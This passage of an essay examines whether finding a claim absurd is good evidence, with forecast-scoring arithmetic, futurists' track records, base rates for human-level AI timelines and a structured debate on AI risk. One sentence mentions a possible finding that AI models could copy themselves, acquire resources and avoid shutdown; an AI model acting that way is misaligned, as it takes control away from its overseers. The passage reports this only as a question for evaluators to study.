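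Newspaper reports from the time make the prosecution look less foolish. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) lists allegations that the defendants lied about paying dividends out of profits and about the commercial value of the radio telephone. According to The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913), the prosecutor told the jury that the company had paid 12% dividends out of the proceeds of share sales. He also said that its selling agent handed over only $5 a share when the price had reached $30, and that the Navy had found the company's sets useless. Neither report mentions the Atlantic. The jury acquitted de Forest (Wollheim, *Lee de Forest*, 1962). In *Early Radio Industry Development (1897-1914)*, the radio historian Thomas White says that insiders siphoned large sums from the share sales, and that de Forest took no part but ignored warnings.

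De Forest's forecast was also less accurate than it sounds. White reports that in August 1908 de Forest promised a voice link between New York and Paris within a year, and that newspapers were still announcing the link as imminent in late 1909. De Forest's company mostly used arc transmitters, which never managed it. Engineers at the telephone company AT&T succeeded in 1915 with a vacuum-tube transmitter, after AT&T had bought commercial rights to de Forest's radio patents, according to White's *Pre-War Vacuum-tube Transmitter Development (1914-1917)*. De Forest had invented a suitable device years earlier but used it only for receiving. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008), a popular retelling, credits him with the 1915 transmission.

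An investor who laughed at the promise in 1908 would therefore have been right to keep his money and to doubt that the promise would be met in 1909, but wrong about what radio could eventually do.

W. H. G. Bullard, a Navy captain, handled the same feeling better. AT&T's engineers told him they meant to talk across the Atlantic, and one of them later recalled Bullard saying that he'd had no faith in the idea and had assumed it came from people who knew nothing about radio. But the engineers had excellent reputations and wanted to spend their own money, so Bullard listened politely and let them try. Although he found the idea implausible, he could still see that these people were unlikely to propose nonsense.

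### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken judgements of impossibility into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Clarke's example, in the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a *failure of imagination*, the decisive facts are still unknown and the expert doesn't allow for them. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever find out what the stars are made of, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

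A failure of nerve resembles ignoring the balloon calculation. A failure of imagination is harder to guard against, because someone can make it while reasoning correctly from everything known at the time. If Landgrebe and Smith are wrong that no future mathematics could model a brain, their mistake would be a failure of imagination.

Clarke sometimes went further. The writer Kevin Kelly, at The Technium, draws from Clarke the dilemma that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one will be unbelievable. This is too strong, since some ordinary predictions come true. Even if every correct prediction sounded unbelievable, most unbelievable predictions could still be false.

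Neither Clarke's collection nor the Churchlands' list of truths that people once found inconceivable shows how often such doubts are mistaken. Clarke wrote, in the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), that it is instructive to see how other prophets have succeeded and "even more instructive to see where they have failed". One of Yudkowsky's readers thought that Yudkowsky's evidence was selected in the same way. The reader agreed that the heuristic did terribly on things that looked absurd a century ago and then happened, but called these "a highly self-selected sample". Another reader quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

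The effect can be large. Suppose people made 1,000 absurd-sounding claims in 1900 and 20 came true. A century later, writers remember 18 of the 20 true claims, because they make good stories, but only 10 of the 980 false ones. Of the 28 remembered claims, 64% were true, compared with 2% of the original 1,000.

### What it costs to call something absurd

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic did worse than "maximum entropy", and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". Maximum entropy means spreading probability as evenly as possible over the outcomes, which for a true-or-false claim means 50% each way.

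We can test this arithmetically by scoring forecasts. A standard penalty, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 1 bit if she gave it 50%, 2 bits if she gave it 25%, and about 6.6 bits if she gave it 1%. A lower total across forecasts is better.

Suppose someone hears ten claims, calls them all absurd, and means that each has a 1% chance of coming true. One of them does. Under logarithmic scoring, where lower is better, the nine false claims add only 0.13 bits to his score and the true one adds 6.64, for a total of about 6.8. If he had said "I don't know" every time, meaning 50%, he would have scored 10 bits.

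| Probability given to each claim | Total penalty if one in ten comes true | Share that must come true before 50% would have scored better |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 bits | |
| 10% | 4.7 bits | 27% |
| 1% | 6.8 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 10% |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 5% |

Someone who is wrong about one "absurd" claim in ten does better than someone who has no opinion either way, if "absurd" means a probability of 1% rather than one in a million. Saying 10% would have been better still. A reader of the essay on Overcoming Bias, the blog where it first appeared, wrote that calling something absurd is "asking to be smacked hard" when it turns out to be true. The reader calculated that saying 1% when 10% is right makes the score ten times worse on the claim that comes true, but only about 2.4 times better on the other nine combined.

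Another reader noticed that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below 1% or so. He agreed that surface implausibility alone could never justify such a low probability for a prediction about the distant future. But Yudkowsky's comparison with maximum entropy implies that surface implausibility is no evidence at all, and the reader doubted that. He is right in the example above, because someone who lets the absurdity lower his estimate to 10% and no further gets the best score in the table.

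However, "I don't know" doesn't necessarily mean 50%. If only one of ten competing designs can win, a person who knows nothing about them should give each a 10% chance. A 1% estimate does worse than a 10% estimate once more than about 4% of such claims come true. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore easier to defend for detailed predictions, where ignorance already calls for a low number.

### How often old forecasts came true

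Whether the 1% verdict did worse than "I don't know" depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but several researchers have scored old forecasts about technology.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the firm Arb Research score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but incorrectly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two in the air. Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and none of their fiction. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how far the prediction seemed to depart from the conventional wisdom of its day. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems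 ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored these forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each item on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay". Business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months at a time was among the worst.

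Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents against a stricter standard. The event had to happen, and its predicted date could be off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which is six years either way for a twenty-year forecast.

| Forecasts | Number scored | Came true | Penalty per forecast for rating each at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
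| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, all | 389 | 44% | 2.9 bits |
| Their difficult predictions (4 or 5) | 62 | 40% | 2.7 bits |
| Heinlein's difficult predictions | 17 | 6% | 0.4 bits |
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | about 45% | 3.0 bits |
| Mullins, technology | 128 | 37%, on time | 2.4 bits |
| Mullins, expert opinion on any subject | 61 | 16%, on time | 1.1 bits |

The figures for the three writers leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous. Saying "I don't know", or 50%, incurs a penalty of 1 bit per forecast. Someone who gave every difficult prediction by these writers a 1% chance would have incurred nearly three times that penalty on average. But the same person would have done very well on Heinlein's difficult predictions alone, because he got one right and sixteen wrong.

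Dan Luu scored a group of well-known futurists much more harshly. He found 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions accurate, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. All three are below the 15% line, so giving each of their predictions a 1% chance would have scored better than saying "I don't know". But the results depend heavily on who does the scoring. Luu got his 7% from the same list that an admiring article had cited for Kurzweil's 86% accuracy. Karnofsky cites other reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They found about as many true as false predictions for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. Even a friendly check of the Arb data found disagreements. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from an article by Asimov, and its scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

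Timing also matters a great deal. Most of the expert forecasts Mullins checked came from a 1964 report by the think tank RAND. Only 16% came true on schedule, but about a third came true at some point, and those tended to arrive earlier than the experts had expected. A sceptic who called the forecasts absurd would have done tolerably if he meant they wouldn't come true by the predicted date, but badly if he meant they never would. Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat a random guess, which she puts at 21% for this standard. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, because her test could only detect methods that did significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without doing better. Some forecasts were also hard to interpret. The RAND experts expected soldiers to carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed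 they had misunderstood the forecast.

### Why this doesn't settle the matter

None of these is a list of claims that sounded absurd. Kahn and Wiener chose their hundred items because they thought them likely. Muehlhauser points out that no one polled other experts about them in 1967, so we can't tell which would have surprised those experts. Arb's difficult predictions come closest, but the scorers were guessing in 2022 what had seemed strange decades earlier, and a prediction could score a 4 for difficulty just for being "oddly detailed". They lowered one of Clarke's predictions about communications satellites to a 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

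The lists also leave out most of the nonsensical predictions people made. Thoughtful writers rarely predicted perpetual motion machines or pills that would cure everything, and researchers didn't go looking for people who did. If we included every absurd claim made in 1964, the share that came true would probably fall far below 15%. The rate therefore depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which we calculate it. For a strange prediction about technology from someone who has studied the subject, the Arb and Mullins figures suggest that 1% is usually too low. They don't prove Yudkowsky's claim that people would have done better to say 50% about everything that sounded absurd.

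Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comes closer to testing the heuristic itself. He compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Forecasts of no change rarely sound absurd, so we would expect them to do better if a sense of the absurd were a good guide to technology. But people who publish such forecasts have usually picked a subject on which others expect change, so this sample is also selected.

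Enthusiasts incur the same penalty for overconfidence as doubters. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser interprets this as expecting about that share to come true, although he admits the book is ambiguous. If they gave each item 90% and 45% came true, their penalty was 1.9 bits per forecast, so they too would have scored better by saying "I don't know".

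Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communication were correct, against half or fewer in every other field. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) observed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. They couldn't explain why, and found that only the forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who had projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much of everything except electronics. Dismissing forecasts therefore worked much better for undersea colonies than for computers. This is some reason to distrust such dismissals about AI, though predictions about thinking machines also have an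 uneven record.

### Every argument stops somewhere

The blogger Scott Alexander defends the heuristic on different grounds in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, arguing mainly that it was absurd. A reader objected that absurdity is a poor argument, especially from someone who worries about AI risk, which many people find absurd.

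Alexander answers that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of absurdity. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could look into Saudi building costs and confirm that they can't, but then he would be assuming that they haven't secretly developed some amazing construction technology. His only argument against that is that it would be absurd, and any other argument he found would have assumptions of its own. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but questioning all of them would take forever, so at some point everyone has to trust their own judgement.

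Alexander thinks that when arguing with other people, it is fine to stop at the first point they accept. His readers already agreed that Neom was a bad idea, so he didn't need to argue against it. He thinks this isn't fine when people disagree. He once read a book of bad studies in favour of extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only sceptics calling the idea absurd and its believers morons. By this standard, calling human-level AI absurd doesn't answer someone who expects it, since many informed people do.

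It is less clear when a person thinking alone should stop investigating. Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's three conditions but says they only help when somebody hands you clear facts "on a silver platter", not when you are deciding whether to look for facts in the first place. Some people do stop too early, such as the man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys obviously can't turn into humans.

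Because of the regress, we can't do without judgements of absurdity, but some are much better informed than others. People have centuries of experience with building costs, so their sense that nobody can cut them by nine-tenths is some evidence. Looking into the Saudi budget is useful because it replaces an unfamiliar question, whether such a building is possible, with a familiar one about cost. A doubter can do the same with human-level AI by asking which step seems absurd. If he doubts that a program could write a legal contract, he can check, but he has no similar experience to draw on if he doubts that any mechanism could think.

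Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer:

- Make predictions and keep score. If things you rate at 1% happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too soon.
- Look again when someone you trust asks you to and gives you the facts. He finds it a little cowardly to rely on other people for this, but thinks that anyone who can do it is ahead of almost everybody.
- Now and then, check something thoroughly even though you are sure of it. If enough people do this, someone will catch the mistakes.
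- Ask why the idea reached you at all. You can dismiss the thought that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because you had no reason to pick that number. But the Saudi government was promising to build Neom, so calling it absurd means explaining why a government would waste $500 billion.

The scoring arithmetic supports keeping a record of one's predictions, although this helps only slowly with claims about the distant future. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance can't wait for a hundred similar cases to test that estimate, but she can practise on smaller predictions about AI that resolve within a year or two, and find out whether the things she calls absurd keep happening.

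You can ask why an idea reached you, as Captain Bullard did with the telephone engineers. Alexander explains Neom by a megalomaniac king whose subjects are afraid to contradict him. He admits that this is nearly the same as explaining away opponents' beliefs by their motives, a method he hates and thinks always fails, but he has nothing better to offer. Someone who finds human-level AI absurd can likewise point out that the companies predicting it are raising money, as de Forest's was. That is a good reason to discount their promises, but it can't explain away an AI system's mathematical proof that other people have checked.

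## Who bears the burden of proof

Someone who distrusts promises of human-level AI because companies often overpromise is using a *base rate*, meaning how often claims of a given kind have turned out true. People use many base rates they couldn't state. An investor who has listened to a thousand founders may lose interest in the next one within a minute without being able to explain why. If nearly all of the thousand failed, her reaction is a good forecast, even if she can't refute the business plan.

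The best case for counting the feeling of implausibility as evidence is that it can come from experience. A person who hears for years that fusion power, flying cars and a cure for cancer are almost here, and watches the promised dates go by, comes to doubt such announcements. She may be right to think human-level AI unlikely even if she has no answer to the arguments for it.

A low base rate raises the *burden of proof*, which is how strong the arguments for a claim must be before it deserves belief. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of only 4. So the burden depends heavily on which number the feeling of implausibility stands for.

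### "That's too wild"

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), tried to work this out for the sceptics. He was defending bold forecasts about AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He gave such AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He had at first found such claims too wild himself.

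He suggests that people who react like this, but can't find a flaw in the argument, usually have in mind a simple view of the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. That view may be oversimplified, but it is relevant. If a founder says that his startup will be the next Google, a listener can reply that almost no startups end up like Google, whatever their founders expect. The founder then has to explain what makes his company different.

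Karnofsky considers the base rates that a sceptic about AI might have in mind. The lowest comes from history as a whole. He puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%, but if humanity's future is about as long as its past, a century picked at random has only between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance. He replies that this century is plainly not typical, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history. He also argues that if people ever spread through the galaxy, they could well start within the next thousand centuries, which gives each of those about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so the evidence about AI has to make up the difference.

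The point about growth is weaker than it looks, because a century can be unusual in many ways and rapid growth makes human-level AI more likely only if the two are connected. They probably are, but showing this requires an argument about AI. The base rate is also for a much larger claim, that a given century is the most important one, and human-level AI could arrive in a century that isn't.

Another base rate is economic growth, which has been a few percent a year worldwide for two centuries. The AI Karnofsky describes might raise it to 100% or more, which he considers a reasonable ground for doubt, especially about forecasts that such AI will arrive by 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extrapolates from the whole record predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't put much weight on those dates, partly because the model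 can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. He uses them only to show that "the world doesn't change that fast" depends on how far back one looks.

He also thinks people exaggerate how often AI researchers have raised false alarms. Many people have wrongly believed that their own cause was hugely important, so he tells readers to ask whether the arguments for this one are better.

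His general complaint is that most of these objections could be raised against almost any claim. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he calls it a "dangerous reasoning pattern" to follow rules that would reliably lead them to deny it. But this doesn't show that the rules are bad, because a good rule for forming beliefs can still give the wrong answer in rare cases. For example, it is reasonable for every founder to expect not to build the next Google, even though the founder who does build it will have been wrong.

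The complaint works better against a rule for deciding what to investigate. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who finds the subject too wild, suspects self-delusion, doesn't trust herself to judge the arguments and worries that the people discussing them are few and like-minded. She asks him to call back when hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus. Karnofsky sympathises with her worries but not her conclusion. He compares waiting for a consensus to waiting during the early months of a pandemic, and argues that if everyone ignored ideas without expert backing, no new idea could gain it. He also thinks publicising the claim is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. These are good reasons to investigate human-level AI and perhaps to prepare for it, but they don't make it more probable.

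### Forecasting from failure alone

A common base rate for human-level AI comes from the field's own record of trying for decades without success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, asks what someone could justifiably conclude from this record alone. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which researchers usually treat as the start of the field. Each year she hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. She knows nothing else about the subject.

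The simplest way to answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an unbroken run never produces certainty. After *n* years of failure, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year.

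By 2021 there had been 65 years of failure, so the chance for 2022 was 1 in 67, or 1.5%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. The chance of failing in each of the next 15 years was

66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81,

which leaves 15/81, or 18.5%, for success by the end of 2036.

This is too generous. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. It also depends on an arbitrary unit of time, because someone who counted months would have put the ten-year figure at 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower chance for the first year, which he takes from the history of comparable projects. If that chance is 1/*N* and the first *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *k* years becomes

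*k* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson considered four reference classes for choosing *N*. The table shows what each class implies for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, after 64 years of failure.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
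| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | above 1 in 3,000 | above 0.5% |

Davidson preferred 1 in 300. He also tried measuring effort by researchers' work, which raised the 4% to 8%, and by computing power, which raised it to 15%. The estimates rose because both were growing so quickly that the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. After combining these versions and allowing a 10% initial chance that human-level AI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His figure for 2060, which Karnofsky cites, was about 13%. With other inputs that Davidson found plausible, the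 2036 figure ranged from 1% to 18%.

A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven millennia before 1956 counted for only 139 modern years, and his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 fell from 4% to 3%. Without the weighting, the chance falls to about 0.2%, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as just as likely to produce human-level AI as a year today.

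Other readers objected to the method itself. A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should also work for mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had partly allowed for this by limiting the first-year chance, so that the method wouldn't predict too many transformative inventions. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, arguing that it makes no sense to give a first trial its own probability. But Davidson presents the first-year chance as a subjective judgement, and the objection would be a serious problem only if someone took that chance for a measurement.

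His most useful finding here is that decades of failure should lower a forecast only slightly. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, then 64 years of failure lower the chance for the following year only to 1 in 364. So someone who gave human-level AI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 couldn't have got that figure from the field's record. She must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. If her only reason for expecting this is that thinking machines seem absurd, her forecast comes almost entirely from that feeling rather than from the base rate.

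These forecasts all date from 2021. Five more years without human-level AI lower Laplace's figure for the next 15 years from 18.5% to 17.4%. In those five years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to settling famous open problems in mathematics, but under this method the period counts as five more failures. Davidson warned that his near-term forecasts were too high because they ignored how far the systems of 2021 were from human level. By late 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low. Lifland and colleagues, who do consider what the systems can do, think an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

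### Distrusting a clever argument

A sceptic can also refuse to be moved by an argument she can't refute. Scott Alexander calls this "epistemic learned helplessness". He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rearranged the chronology of the ancient world, and found him convincing. Then he found the rebuttals convincing too. Other amateur historians had theories that contradicted Velikovsky's and were just as persuasive. Alexander concluded that on this subject his sense of being convinced was not evidence that a theory was true. If false arguments persuade him as often as true ones, being persuaded has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior.

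The forum post *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* applies similar reasoning to the claim that AI could destroy humanity, which goes further than the claim that human-level AI is possible. It notes that even very good theories have often failed in ways nobody foresaw, and that people who argue for the danger gain attention or donations when others believe them. It also argues for distrusting ideas that appear in science fiction. Bad ideas soon disappear unless they make good stories, in which case they spread widely, so among the ideas people have heard of, the ones from fiction are worse on average.

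These rules are reasonable for deciding which arguments are worth studying. Commenters on the post replied that the rules should count for much less once someone has studied the technical arguments, just as an expert's authority counts for less once we know the expert's reasons. The post's author didn't think the rules justified dismissing the danger either. He thought one well-known theory of AI implied about a 99% risk of catastrophe, and he lowered this to 60% to allow for unforeseen mistakes in the theory.

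Alexander limits his rule to carefully built arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his reasoning almost everywhere else. People who follow the rule fall back on their prior, but the rule doesn't specify what that prior should be. It also applies to clever arguments on both sides, so a reader who uses it to ignore the case for human-level AI should also ignore Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical case against it. The rule has much less force against demonstrations, because someone who has watched a program translate a contract doesn't need a persuasive argument that programs can do so.

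### More certain than the premises

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics who argued that nobody can know whether the external world exists. He held up his hands and said that here was one hand and here was another. He thought he was more certain of having hands than of any philosophical premise implying that he couldn't know he had them, so he rejected the premises, even if he couldn't say which was wrong. More recently, Thomas Kelly and other philosophers have defended common sense as evidence against surprising theories.

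A doubter could say the same about AI: "I am more certain that no machine will do everything a person can do than I am of any argument that one will." This position is logically consistent. She can't accept all the premises of a valid argument and reject its conclusion, but she can reject a premise.

Someone who doubts the conclusion of a valid argument must also doubt at least one of its premises, and probability theory sets a minimum for how much. The probability that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. Suppose a doubter gives human-level AI this century a 1% chance, and someone presents a valid argument for it with four premises. Her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points, so she must give at least one premise a probability of about 75% or less. If she would give each premise 95% when she considers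 it separately, her opinions are inconsistent, and she has to change at least one of them.

Moore also had an advantage over her, since he had seen and used his hands every day of his life and his opponents agreed that they seemed to have hands too. Nobody has comparable experience of what computers will do in thirty years, and many well-informed people don't share her certainty. Moore was also answering premises about the nature of knowledge, which are hard to check, whereas premises about the cost of computing or the length of the tasks that AI can finish are often a matter of record. The Moorean reply seems stronger on the question of whether machines understand, where the premises are philosophical, but even there, a machine's lack of understanding is less obvious to most people than the existence of their own hands.

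### Extraordinary claims

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the view that self-improving AI would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed humans. He relies partly on the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks sustained, accelerating growth is unusual enough to put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who predicts it, and that the hypothesis's defenders haven't met it. He also raises more specific objections, such as that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

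The singularity hypothesis goes well beyond human-level AI. A machine could match people at every intellectual task and then improve only slowly, so a reader can accept everything Thorstad says and still expect human-level AI soon.

Ordinary evidence can establish a very unlikely claim, although people sometimes take the maxim to mean that it can't. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,218,337 has won a lottery with ten million tickets. If the paper prints the right number 99% of the time, and otherwise prints a wrong one at random, its readers should be 99% sure that this ticket won, even though its chance beforehand was one in ten million. The report has a likelihood ratio of about a billion, because a mistaken paper would hardly ever print that particular number. Similarly, when an AI program proves an open theorem and a proof checker confirms the proof, the evidence is ordinary,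 but we would be very unlikely to see it if the program couldn't do mathematics.

The maxim also doesn't help people decide which claims are extraordinary, and this became a problem when researchers brought together two groups who both accepted it.

### An eight-week debate

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured debate between eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results, and a version later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The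 concerned participants were mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well.

The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also proposed *cruxes*, which were events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

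| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
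| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics expected something close to human-level AI this century, with slightly more confidence than the other group. Their doubts were about what would follow from it and how soon. The debate shows how people argue when one side finds a claim wild and the other finds it obvious, but because both groups expected such AI, it does not test the feeling that thinking machines are impossible.

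The groups barely converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

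Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of the disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. Both groups thought that long chains of specific events are unlikely. The sceptics concluded that extinction was unlikely because many things would have to go wrong, and the concerned group that survival was unlikely because many things would have to go right.

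Nobody measured how much of the gap these defaults explain. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the defaults' importance from what participants wrote and from the failure of other explanations, and a full analysis was outside the project's scope. One of their measures supports the idea, since news that several leading AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk would have been among the most informative events on the list for the concerned group but uninformative for the median sceptic. The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the results may not hold for other people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a later analysis of podcast interviews, also found that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, not moral values.

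Readers of the organisers' summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, argued over which side bore the burden of proof. One said the concerned group did, because it was predicting a departure from history, and that this might be why it relied on long theoretical arguments. Another agreed but thought this weakened the group's case. He wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records was a very strong sign that its argument was wrong too. That failure would be stronger evidence if those records covered similar questions, but, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, most of the evidence on skilled forecasters concerns geopolitical events within two years.

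### Choosing a reference class

Both groups were citing real history. A commenter on *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". One side says that human prosperity has grown for 12,000 years, and the other replies that almost every species has gone extinct. Both sides can even use the same data. The post used a graph of the world economy to argue that progress would continue as usual, but another commenter pointed out that the fitted curve breaks down in 2047, so the graph hardly supported that conclusion.

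The choice of reference class matters so much because human-level AI has no past cases of its own. An insurer who starts with a poor guess about how often houses burn down will correct it after a few years of claims, but a forecaster who starts with a poor reference class learns only once a year that human-level AI has not yet been built. Davidson's arithmetic shows how slowly those observations correct the forecast. The forecaster's interpretation of the class matters too, since the lowest and highest forecasts in Davidson's table, 0.5% and 12%, both come from the class of ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build.

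A reference class deserves weight if the cause of its members' failures would also make the new case fail. Most startups fail to become Google because they have competitors and there is room for very few companies of that size. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular company will be the one to build human-level AI, but hardly any reason to doubt that some company will. Similarly, the failure of most search engines was no reason to think that nobody would build a good one.

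Someone who picks a reference class should be willing to apply it even when she dislikes the answer. If she trusts long theoretical arguments about AI but not about economics or politics, she may just be protecting a favourite idea, as one reader of the debate suspected of the concerned group. So may a sceptic who cites slow historical change against AI but forgets it when she makes predictions about her own field. When several classes seem relevant, weighing them together, as Davidson did, is safer than picking one. Evidence about the systems themselves should count for more as it accumulates.

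A person whose feeling reflects a base rate doesn't have to be able to state the rate. The investor can't state hers, but she has met a thousand founders and found out what became of them. Nobody has watched a thousand research fields try to build a thinking machine. Most people have seen a long series of promises about new technology, and their feeling can reflect how often such promises come true. But Albright found that forecasts about computing have done better than most, so a person whose doubts come mainly from promises of flying cars and fusion power has probably learned too low a rate for AI.

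## Machine abilities wrongly ruled out and wrongly expected

People have often said that computers would never do certain things, or not for a very long time, and computers have since done several of them. Other people promised that computers would soon have abilities that took decades to develop. Writers on AI like quoting both kinds of mistake but often misquote them, so each person's words and reasons are worth checking. Only denials based on a feeling alone directly test the intuition of implausibility, because the others rest on induction from past failures or on an argument.

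### Chess and Go

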